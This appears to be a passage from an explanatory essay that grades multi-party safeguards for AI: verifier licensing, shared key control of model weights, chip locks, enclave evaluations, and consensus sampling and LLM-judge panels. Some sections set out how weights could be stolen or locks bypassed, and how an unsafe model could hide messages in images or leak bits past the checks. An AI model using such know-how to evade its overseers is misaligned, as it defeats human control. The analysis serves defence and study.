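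Suppose such a body rechecks every approval and misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the developer has a 41% chance of finding a lax verifier, the chance of a wrongful approval is 4.1%, because the overseer must also fail. That is better than the 10% chance with a single regulator, but if the overseer is captured, the chance returns to 41%. The public is safe if either the overseer or all five verifiers are honest. The second condition is hard to meet, so the public must rely mostly on the overseer.

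Real overseers also check only a sample. If this one rechecked a fifth of approvals, the 41% would fall only to about 34%, so most of the benefit would have to come from deterrence. If fear of losing their licences cut each verifier's chance of being lax from 10% to 2%, a developer could find a lax one 9.6% of the time, even before any rechecks.

Deterrence works only if verifiers can't predict which cases the overseer will examine. Former staff of the board that oversees US auditors gave the accounting firm KPMG confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG revised some of its audit records before the inspections. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle related charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

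The board is also within political reach. The SEC appoints its members, and new SEC leadership replaced its chair in 2021 and again in 2025. One appointing body can therefore affect the supervision of a whole profession, though neither change shows that the board went easier on auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who licenses and supervises all the verifiers.

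A licensing body can also create a shared blind spot. Under the July text, it must judge every element of an applicant's testing plan adequate before granting a licence. If it favours one test for biological risk, all the verifiers will probably use that test and miss the same dangers. Requiring at least some verifiers to use different methods would make their results harder to compare but their failures more independent.

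### The case for trusting one regulator

All the calculations so far treat reliance on a single body as a weakness. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) gives an economic reason to accept that reliance. A bank robber has to overcome the guards and then the police, and may still go to prison. An attacker on a blockchain that works without the law's protection has to overcome only the equivalent of the guards. The blockchain must therefore keep paying for enough security to make an attack unprofitable, and that cost doubles if the possible gain doubles. Bitcoin's miners provide this security, and in recent years they have received an average of about $36 million a day.

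Courts and police are much cheaper for each transaction they protect. One police force covers many banks, and the threat of prison deters crimes that never come to trial. Budish's condition for traditional security is that

cost of beating the guards + cost of beating the police + (chance of being caught × punishment) > gain from the attack.

A developer thinking of deceiving a verifier makes the same calculation. Additional verifiers, like additional guards, must be paid again for every new model, while a credible penalty adds little cost however many models there are.

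The proposed penalties may be too low to deter developers on their own. Suppose hiding a dangerous ability is worth $500 million to a developer, and the chance of being caught is 20%. If the penalty is the only deterrent, it has to exceed $2.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, one reporting violation that lasts a year could cost at most $365 million, which is an expected penalty of $73 million given the 20% chance of being caught. Under the EU AI Act, a developer with a turnover of $50 billion risks a fine of $1.5 billion, an expected penalty of $300 million. Verifiers therefore remain useful even to someone who relies on the courts, because they raise the chance of catching a developer.

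The FRONTIER Act would also give licensed verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). Without some protection, few organisations might take the job. But most victims could not successfully sue a verifier that, like TÜV Rheinland, was accused of carelessness rather than deliberate harm. The SAFE AI Act would be tougher on developers, making them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

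Elected governments also have a claim to make these decisions, however reliable those governments are. The July text defines a model as acceptably safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so somebody has to decide how many lives to risk for a new medicine or faster economic growth. A verifier hired by the developer has no right to make that choice for everyone else, even if its tests are excellent.

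In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for standards set by "the government, not AI companies" (ARI, 2026). Jacobs made the same point when she and her colleagues released the SAFE AI outline: "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Counting honest parties does not measure this kind of authority, because private verifiers are still private even if they all agree.

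Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that the government lacks the staff to do the testing. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the FRONTIER Act would draw on specialists' expertise and competition between them, while leaving the Commerce Department to set the licensing criteria. This argument supports using private testers, but not letting developers choose them.

The more serious problem with relying on one regulator is that punishment and elections both come after the harm. PIP's founder received a four-year prison sentence in 2013, and French courts were still ruling on TÜV Rheinland's liability in 2021. By then PIP had long been in liquidation and could not compensate its victims. A developer whose model caused a disaster might also owe far more than it owned, so a larger fine would not deter it further. Voters can remove a government that protected the company only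 if they find out that it did so.

Elected officials could decide how much risk is acceptable and still submit their judgement to an outside check. For the most dangerous models, a law could assign two verifiers at random and let either one delay a release until the regulator published its reasons for allowing it. If the verifiers failed independently, both would be lax only 1% of the time, but they would delay almost 10% of safe models.

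## Grading shared key control over AI models and chips

An order to withdraw a dangerous model works only if the developer obeys it. Some researchers would rather keep the model, or the chips it runs on, locked until several parties approve. Those parties could be senior staff at one company, a developer and its regulator, or a group of international bodies.

The approval formulas apply directly to such a lock, but they assume that nobody can bypass the key holders to reach the model or the chips, which is often false.

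### Dividing a key among three holders

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. If a developer encrypts them, the stored file is useless without the key. The method that NIST's five friends used to share a secret, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, can also divide this key. With a threshold of two, the method hides the key in a straight line instead of a curve.

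Suppose the key is 7, with arithmetic that wraps around at 11. The developer picks a slope at random, say 3, and uses the line

p(x) = 7 + 3x.

The key is the value at x = 0. Ann, Ben and Cat receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5.

Ann and Ben can find the key by doubling Ann's share and subtracting Ben's, which gives 20 − 2 = 18 and wraps around to 7. Ben and Cat can subtract twice Cat's share from three times Ben's, which gives 6 − 10 = −4 and also wraps around to 7.

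On his own, Ben knows only that the line passes through the point (2, 2). As in NIST's example, every possible key is consistent with what he knows, so a single holder learns nothing about the key, no matter how fast their computer is.

If one holder loses a share, the other two can still open the model, so this would not repeat the cryptologists' failed election. The key is vulnerable when two holders combine their shares, because the whole key then exists on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy it. Other methods let the holders decrypt a file jointly without rebuilding the key, but the decrypted weights still end up in a computer's memory.

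### Splitting the model or computing on shares

The parties could each hold part of the model instead of sharing a key. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-party version in which Alice holds the first layer of the model and Bob holds the rest. To train it, Alice runs data through her layer and sends the result to Bob. He finishes the calculation, measures the error and sends back the corrections for her layer. Training or running the model always requires both of them, whereas a shared key controls only the unlocking.

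The drawback is that Bob holds working parts of the model, so he could fill Alice's layer with random numbers and train it until the model works again. Martic and colleagues measure the difficulty of doing this as a fraction of the original training cost. If a model cost $100 million to train and the fraction is 0.05, a dishonest Bob can complete it for $5 million.

In the experiments, an attacker tried to complete image classifiers and game-playing programs that had missing parameters. The game-playing programs were harder to complete, because the attacker lacked records of how the trained program had played. The type and position of the missing parameters mattered much more than their number. Networks with residual connections, which carry data past a layer, were easier to complete than those without, and today's large language models have such connections. The measured retraining effort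 is an upper limit, since a cleverer attacker might find a faster method. However, the attacker in the experiments had all the original training data, which a real one might not have.

In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024) split the language model Llama 3.1 8B across computers connected over the internet. The owner's machine kept the first and last layers. The other layers were divided into two parts, and three servers ran each part so that a majority could outvote a faulty server. A 150-token answer (a token is a word or part of one) took 212 seconds, compared with five seconds on a single machine.

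According to Shrestha and colleagues, one honest server is enough to stop the others from reconstructing the whole model, which is true if only one server holds each part. With three copies of each part, two dishonest servers holding different parts could combine them even if the other four servers were honest. To protect the divided layers, all three servers holding one of the parts must therefore be honest. The extra copies made wrong answers less likely but theft easier, although the thieves would still have to retrain the layers kept on the owner's machine.

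With secure multiparty computation, no one holds a working part of the model. Each holder has a random-looking share of every number and calculates with the shares. Suppose numbers wrap around at 11, so that 11 becomes 0, and one weight is 5. Two holders could have the shares 9 and 7, which add up to 16, or 5 after wrapping. To multiply the weight by 3, each holder triples their own share, getting 5 and 10 after wrapping. These add up to 15, or 4 after wrapping, the same as 5 × 3. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder because the holders must exchange messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for each token.

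Homomorphic encryption lets one computer calculate with encrypted numbers it cannot read, while several parties share the key to the result. In 2018, Martic and colleagues estimated the computing overhead at more than 24 times for multiparty computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption.

The option with the least overhead is ordinary software that won't copy or run the weights until enough people approve. It barely slows the model, but anyone who can change the software or reach the storage behind it can bypass the approval rule.

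| What the parties share | What a group below the threshold can do | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| The key | Learn nothing about the key | Almost none after unlocking |
| The model's layers | Retrain the missing layers, perhaps cheaply | Little extra computing, but long delays over the internet |
| Encrypted numbers | Learn nothing about the weights | More than 24 or 1,000 times the computing, on 2018 figures |
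| The right to approve, in software | Nothing through the software, but perhaps everything by going around it | Almost none, apart from the approvers' time |

In all four cases, a group below the threshold may still be large enough to block rightful use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) called for proofs of concept of shared control through splitting, encrypted computation and protected hardware. Developers that want several people to approve access today will therefore probably use software approvals, perhaps with a divided key.

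### Two-person rules for model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels for AI developers. At the lowest, SL1, a company gives only relevant groups of employees access to the weights and logs who uses that access. Any of those employees could copy the weights, so preventing theft requires all of them to be honest, though the log may identify the thief afterwards.

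SL5 is for companies that expect to be a top target of the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a first draft of its requirements in March. The draft builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls and keeps its numbering. Four of the controls limit what one insider or supplier can do:

- AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve sensitive commands. For operations on the weights, at least one must be a "custodian", with the highest of five staff clearances. Divided keys or approval software enforce the rule.
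- PE-2(3) requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the secure areas.
- SC-7(10) requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the computers holding the weights.
- SC-29 requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites, so a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic.

The value of the two-person rule depends heavily on how many people can approve. Suppose any two custodians can approve a copy of the weights, and each has an independent 1% chance of working for a foreign state.

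| Number of custodians | Chance of theft if one can approve | Chance of theft if two must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |

A company with fifty custodians and a two-person rule is in nearly as much danger as one with ten custodians and no such rule. Reducing the number of custodians costs less than most security hardware, but having very few makes it harder to find two in an emergency.

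The custodians may not fail independently either. RAND explains that a recruiter can hide which country or organisation they work for and invent a cause that suits the employee's beliefs. The same agency could tell one custodian that the company should be more open and another that AI development should slow down, without either knowing about the other. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, but that does little against an agency that has recruited both. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private background checks may be inadequate and that companies may need government help.

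The speed limit on outgoing data still works if both approvers are dishonest. The draft lets each company set its own limit. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, sending out a two-terabyte model would take about 231 days. But the draft also lets companies move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives, so two dishonest approvers would probably try to take a drive.

The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Companies do not publish their levels, but the speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security* estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

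### Trials in which either side could refuse

A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that encrypts its own memory, so the computer's owner should not be able to read its contents. The chip can also sign a report, called an attestation, of exactly which software the enclave is running. Two organisations that distrust each other can each check this report before sending in their secrets.

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tried shared control of an AI evaluation with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. A researcher wrote test code using dummy versions of the model and the questions (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). Anthropic and the Institute then reviewed and signed the code, and the enclave ran only what both had signed. Under this 2-of-2 approval rule, one honest organisation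 could block an improper test, but either organisation could also block a proper one.

The whole process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and reaching agreement took most of the rest. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public biology questions as stand-ins for secret material. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not protect either organisation's real secrets.

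In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Two evaluators, the non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) put the extra computing at less than 5%, far less than encrypted computation adds.

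They argue that a thief would need the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude. Users can check most of the software by rebuilding it from public source code and comparing the result with the signed report. This check relies on a 1-of-N assumption, because one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

The trial did not meet this standard. Google supplied the model, ran the cloud service and verified the attestation. The evaluators could not inspect some of Google's code for running the model. Outsiders could not build an exact copy of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. If we count Google as one party, as L2BEAT would, the evaluators depended on it at almost every step to keep their prompts secret. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. Using another company's cloud and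 an independent verifier would make the next trial more convincing.

An enclave also cannot distinguish a reasonable refusal from a self-serving one. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that in OpenMined's projects up to then, model owners could refuse any question. A developer could approve harmless tests and refuse the one most likely to embarrass it. Beers and Toner suggest laws requiring companies to accept important research. A public body could then decide which tests qualify, and the developer would keep its veto only over code that might expose the weights.

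### Ways around the key holders

Suppose any three of five key holders can unlock a model, and each has a 10% chance of approving a wrongful request. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three approve it is about 0.9%.

The model also has to run somewhere. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an administrator copies the decrypted weights, and a 1% chance that somebody at the chip maker has left a way in. The chance of theft by any of these routes is then

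1 − 0.9914 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 6.8%.

Requiring all five key holders to approve would reduce the risk of theft only to 6.0%, and legitimate requests would fail 41% of the time. Halving the risk from the administrator would reduce it to 4.3% without delaying anyone. Preventing theft takes three honest key holders, an honest administrator and an honest chip maker, so either the administrator or the chip maker could enable theft alone, despite the advertised 3-of-5 rule. The whole system should get the same grade as its weakest route.

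The SL5 draft acknowledges that its protections depend on trusting the chip maker. Its chips would accept only firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) that the manufacturer has signed. But the firmware enforces all the other protections, so the manufacturer could switch them off by signing a malicious version. Someone who altered the chip in the factory could also bypass all the protections.

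The owner of the building may be a threat too. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial enclaves come with no guarantee against physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted from Intel machines the keys that enclaves use to sign their reports. A cloud provider that did this could fake a report without the chip maker's help, so one dishonest company would be enough where the usual argument requires two.

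Theft of a model is also permanent. If the 6.8% is an annual risk, the chance of at least one theft within five years is about 30%. After the Ronin theft, Sky Mavis could raise the signing threshold to protect future deposits. A developer that raises its threshold after its weights are stolen protects only its own copy, because the thief can use the stolen copy without anyone's approval and give it to others.

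### Buterin's weekly signatures for AI chips

Anyone who steals a model still needs chips to run it, so a lock on the chips could limit stolen models and models that a developer builds in secret.

Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) proposes such a lock to slow AI down in an emergency. He would try legal liability first, and turn to hardware if he became convinced that liability was too weak. Every industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that lets the chip run only if it receives a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt.

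The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not keep one country's data centres running while stopping another's, and a government could not quietly exempt its own army. Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two while people prepare. He expects the benefit to be temporary, since a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later.

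Suppose the bodies must decide whether AI development has become too dangerous to continue, and each independently errs 10% of the time in either direction. The chances are the same as for the three election trustees. Under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule, the chips keep running 0.1% of the time when there is danger, and stop 27.1% of the time when there is none. Under a 2-of-3 rule, each error occurs 2.8% of the time.

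These figures cover a single decision, but the chips need new signatures 52 times a year. Even bodies that always judge correctly could miss a deadline because of a broken machine or a cyberattack. If each body independently misses 1% of its weekly deadlines, a 3-of-3 rule has a 79% chance of at least one accidental halt in a year.

| Signatures needed to continue | Wrongful continuation, per decision | Wrongful halt, per decision | At least one accidental halt in a year |
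|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 79% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

A grace period would reduce accidental halts. If the chips stopped only after two missed weeks in a row, the 3-of-3 rule would cause an accidental halt in about 4% of years. But a deliberate halt could then take up to two weeks to work, instead of one. Even one week is too slow for an AI system that can cause harm within hours, so the lock suits dangers that build up over months.

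### Which error is worse

Moving from a 2-of-3 to a 3-of-3 rule makes wrongful continuation 2.7 percentage points less likely when there is danger, but makes a wrongful halt 24.3 points more likely when there is none. The second change is nine times as large, so if danger and safety are equally likely, the stricter rule is worthwhile only if a wrongful continuation does more than nine times as much harm as a wrongful halt. If only one decision in a hundred involves danger, a wrongful continuation must do about 900 times as much harm.

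A disaster that killed millions of people would easily pass that test when compared with a halt that the bodies corrected a week later. But a wrongful halt would stop AI systems that hospitals and power companies might by then depend on, and a long one could kill people. Frequent false alarms would also give governments a reason to abandon the lock before it was needed. A 2-of-3 rule therefore looks better for routine operation, unless the bodies can keep their error rate far below 10%.

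The 0.1% figure assumes that the three bodies err independently, but international bodies often share members and funders. If there were a 2% chance that one powerful government could make all three sign, the chance of wrongful continuation under a 3-of-3 rule would rise to about 2%, even if each body's overall error rate were still 10%. Choosing bodies funded by different governments would reduce this risk more than adding a fourth body with the same backers.

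A body might also refuse to sign until it gets something it wants, such as a larger budget or a change in an unrelated treaty. Under a 3-of-3 rule, any one body could make this threat, because each can stop nearly all the world's AI data centres. A government that controls one body could use the same threat against richer rivals. It would have to stop its own data centres too, since the signatures work for every chip, but that would do little to deter a country that has few data centres or has secretly built chips without the lock. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a second body would also have to refuse. It would also help to require a published reason for each refusal and to have a procedure for replacing a body that abuses its power.

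The opposite danger is that companies and governments with money at stake will press the bodies to keep signing. The 3-of-3 rule is stronger against this pressure because one body's refusal to sign is enough to block the others.

### Chips that the lock does not cover

The lock cannot stop chips that were built without it. If those chips provide 20% of the world's AI computing power, a pause can cut the total by at most 80%, which falls short of Buterin's target. If total computing power doubles every year, every new chip has the lock and no old chips retire, the share without the lock would take about 3.3 years to fall below 10%. Buterin's proposal is for a world in which dangerous AI might be only five years away, so manufacturers would have to start adding the lock early.

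He suggests random inspections to find tampered chips. If 1% of chips have a disabled lock that an inspection would reveal, checking 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspections would not help if the manufacturer had put the same hidden bypass into every chip and the inspectors could not recognise it. A manufacturer that could sign new firmware might also remove the lock remotely, which would let one company overrule the signatures of three international bodies.

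In June 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a more adaptable kind of lock. A separate "guarantee processor" would monitor what an AI chip does, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The processor could enforce specific rules, such as a limit on the computing power used to train one model, without stopping every other use. During a ban on large new training runs, hospitals could keep running approved models, so a mistaken restriction would do much less harm. The design would be open source so outsiders could look for hidden bypasses, though they would still have to confirm that factories had built the published design.

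The rules could be updated, so the most important threshold would be the number of governments needed to change them. If any four of five governments could approve an update, two could block it. An outdated rule might then stay in force for years, but the chips would keep working while the governments argued, whereas under Buterin's scheme a disagreement stops them. Requiring only three approvals would make updates easier, but it would also let three governments impose a rule that favours their own companies. The four authors described the technology as challenging to build, so it probably won't be ready for an emergency in the next year or two.

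### Lessons from the internet's root key

A widely used system for authenticating web addresses already depends on regular signatures from a shared key. When a computer looks up an address, it can check a chain of digital signatures to confirm that the answer is genuine. The chain starts with the root key, which ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps at two sites, in California and Virginia.

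ICANN normally holds a signing ceremony four times a year. Each site has seven volunteer "crypto officers" from the internet community, and at least three must take part. Under a 3-of-7 rule alone, five officers would have to be honest to prevent misuse. But each officer holds only a key to a deposit box, which is inside a safe that ICANN staff have to open. The box contains a smartcard that helps activate the signing device. Misusing the root key through the normal procedure therefore requires dishonest staff as well as dishonest officers. Staff follow a published script, and anyone can watch online.

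Seven other volunteers hold cards for recovering the root key from an encrypted backup if the signing devices fail. Recovery takes five of them, so it is still possible if two lose their cards, and three honest holders can prevent misuse of the backup. The higher threshold makes sense for a procedure that ICANN hopes never to use, because a few days' delay would matter less than letting someone rebuild the key elsewhere.

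Holding ceremonies regularly also reveals faults. In February 2020, ICANN postponed a ceremony for several days because a safe would not open and a locksmith had to drill into the safe. The internet kept working because earlier signatures were still valid. That April, the pandemic prevented most officers from travelling. Several sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN staff and watched the ceremony remotely, and the staff produced enough signatures for nine months instead of the usual three. The officers had given up most of their power to stop the staff during that ceremony.

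The international bodies in Buterin's scheme could copy the public scripts, the outside witnesses and the separate backup holders, but not the advance signatures. If they published nine months of approvals to get through a pandemic, they would lose the power to pause the chips during that time. They would also need to hold far more ceremonies, 156 a year between them if each body signed weekly. Their job would be harder too, because they would have to judge whether AI had become too dangerous, while the crypto officers only have to confirm that staff are following the script.

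A chip could reduce the strain by responding differently to a halt order than to missing approvals. It might stop at its next weekly check-in if any two bodies had signed a halt order, but keep running for four weeks without new approvals. A jammed safe would then stop the chip only if the repair took more than a month. However, a data centre that hid the order from its chips could keep them running for up to four more weeks.

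## Grading oversight by several AI models

Developers also use AI models to check other AI models, in which case the N parties are the models. Perhaps nobody knows which of them are safe, and reading their output may not be enough to find out. A model could hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture, or a security flaw in working code, in ways that no reviewer can reliably detect.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a way to get a safe answer from a group of models without finding out which members are bad. The user chooses two numbers: s, how many of the k models to assume are safe, and R, how many attempts to allow. Each attempt works like this:

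1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability with which each of the k models would have produced exactly that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain, which means giving no answer.

Human reviewers could not follow this procedure, because it requires each reviewer to state the probability that they would have produced exactly the same output. Most language models can calculate this for any text, but a person can't say how likely they were to draw exactly the same picture of a cat.

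The main theorem limits the chance of producing an unsafe output to R times the average risk of the s safest models. It holds for any set of unsafe outputs, even one that nobody has defined. In one attempt, the chance of drawing a given output is the average of the probabilities that the k models assign to it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed the average for the s safest models. Making R attempts multiplies the risk by at most R.

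### Three models and one bad output

Suppose two safe models each answer A or B with equal probability, and a third always gives an unsafe answer, X. The user sets s = 2 and R = 3.

If the draw produces X, the three probabilities are 0, 0 and 1. The two lowest average 0, so the method never accepts X. If the draw produces A, the probabilities are ½, ½ and 0. The two lowest average ¼ and all three average ⅓, so the method accepts A with probability ¼ ÷ ⅓ = ¾. It accepts B with the same probability. Each attempt therefore has a ⅔ × ¾ = ½ chance of giving an answer, and all three attempts fail (½)³ = 12.5% of the time.

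With s = 1, only the lowest figure counts. Every answer gets a zero from at least one model, so the bad model makes the group always abstain. With s = 3, the method accepts the first answer it draws and returns X a third of the time.

Choosing s sets an approval rule, because an output can get through only if at least k − s + 1 models give it some chance. That number corresponds to t in the earlier formulas. Keeping X out requires s honest models, meaning models that almost never produce X, and getting an answer requires k − s + 1 models that could all have produced it.

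| s | Honest models needed for safety | Models that must share an answer for liveness | X comes out | No answer after three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Never | Always |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Never | 12.5% |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 33.3% | Never |

Allowing more attempts makes the method abstain less often but weakens its guarantee. If safe models produce a certain harm once in a billion answers, ten attempts raise the limit only to once in 100 million. But in a 2025 talk with the same title as the paper, Adam Kalai pointed out that today's models may fail about 5% of the time when someone tries to trick them, and a limit ten times that high, 50%, gives no protection. The method therefore suits harms that a safe model would cause only by a very unlikely accident, such as hiding a particular secret number in a picture.

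The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that a bad model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information per answer, which is 2 bits with three attempts. Over 34 answers, the limit reaches 68 bits, enough to leak a 20-digit card number.

### Experiments with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, with 30 prompts such as a lighthouse in a storm. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the generator. The third hid a 20-digit number in each picture, and a decoder recovered the number every time. Picking a source at random would release a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 released no such pictures. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

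The test found no failures in 30 prompts, but a true failure rate as high as 12% would be consistent with that result. The two safe sources were also the same model, so they agreed perfectly about what was likely, as the safe models do in the example with A and B. The test confirms that the arithmetic works on real images but provides little evidence about two safe models from different companies.

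A second experiment used random 64-bit strings with hidden messages of 1 to 16 bits. The method suppressed long messages much better than short ones. This follows from the theorem, because even a safe source appears to hide any given one-bit message half the time by chance.

### How little safe models may overlap

The main obstacle is that two perfectly safe models may rarely produce the same answer. Their overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of the two probabilities the models assign to each output. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no possible outputs in common.

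The method in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) inspired consensus sampling. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of language models in the same way, one on each half of a dataset, and their figures for the larger pair imply an overlap of roughly 80% on each token. If the overlap shrank by that factor at every token, it would be far below one in a million on a 100-token answer, and the group would practically always abstain. The real decline may be slower, since a model tends to continue the style of punctuation used at the start of a text. Even so, Kalai and colleagues concede that the overlap between existing models may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer.

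They suggest designing the models so that they overlap. For example, several large models could give hints to a small model that is unlikely to hide anything, and the small model would write the answer. Overlap is also easier to get when few answers are possible, as with a chemical formula or a yes-or-no decision.

Models trained by different groups in different ways are less likely to share a dangerous flaw, which helps safety, but they are also less likely to agree on an answer, which hurts liveness. Better engineering may not remove this tradeoff.

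The analysis assumes that each model's probabilities are genuine, so the user also has to trust whoever runs the models and reports their probabilities. If one company does this for all k models, that part of the system is 1-of-1.

### A version that always answers

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), Cui, Fu and colleagues object that frequent abstention makes the method impractical. Their alternative, reliable consensus sampling, makes the same R attempts but never abstains. If every attempt fails, it takes the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them. It adds up the k − s highest probabilities for each and returns the output with the largest total.

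In the example with A, B and X, this last step occurs in 12.5% of runs. It selects X whenever at least two of the three rejected outputs were X, because the bad model gives X a probability of 1 while no model gives A or B more than ½. The modified method therefore returns the unsafe answer in about 9% of all runs. The original method would have abstained in each of those runs, so the last step turns most of the liveness failures into safety failures.

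The extra risk is at most the chance that all R attempts fail, so it shrinks quickly with more attempts if the safe models overlap well. The new version is meant to help when they overlap little, but in that case the last step determines nearly every answer.

Cui and colleagues report a fivefold improvement in the "safe rate", the share of runs in which a safe model supplied the answer. It averaged 77% over their tests, against 13% for the original method. But the original abstained in 76% of runs, and the safe rate counts an abstention as a failure. Once safe answers and abstentions are subtracted, an unsafe model supplied the answer in about 12% of runs under the original method and 23% under the new one. The unsafe models were simulated by altering the probabilities of safe ones. Someone who needs a reply from a customer-service system might accept more answers from unsafe models in return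 for fewer abstentions, but this makes little sense when nobody can detect the harm afterwards.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The theorem requires s of the models to be safe on the same prompt. It doesn't require them to fail independently, but s of them being safe at once is harder to count on if they share weaknesses. Independence matters even more when developers use AI models as judges, which grade or compare other models' outputs and often decide by vote.

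*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer. One dataset contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and a second contained 349 models' answers to another 12,032. In the first, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In the second, which offered more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. A third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, also showed strongly correlated errors.

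Random picking sets a low baseline for how often models agree on a wrong answer, since some wrong answers attract everybody. Shared mistakes of this kind are probably also why Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed together. For oversight, the cause matters less than the result, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves in this way, especially models from the same company.

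When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

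Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right. It is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

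Nine judge models then marked the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also links overrating to shared failures, which it finds even among models without a common ancestry.

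Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in the same band from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers can't explain this, and they tested only multiple-choice questions.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Several 2026 studies convert the correlation between judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges. If N judges have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always err together, the panel is worth

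N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that choose the better of two responses.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
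|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

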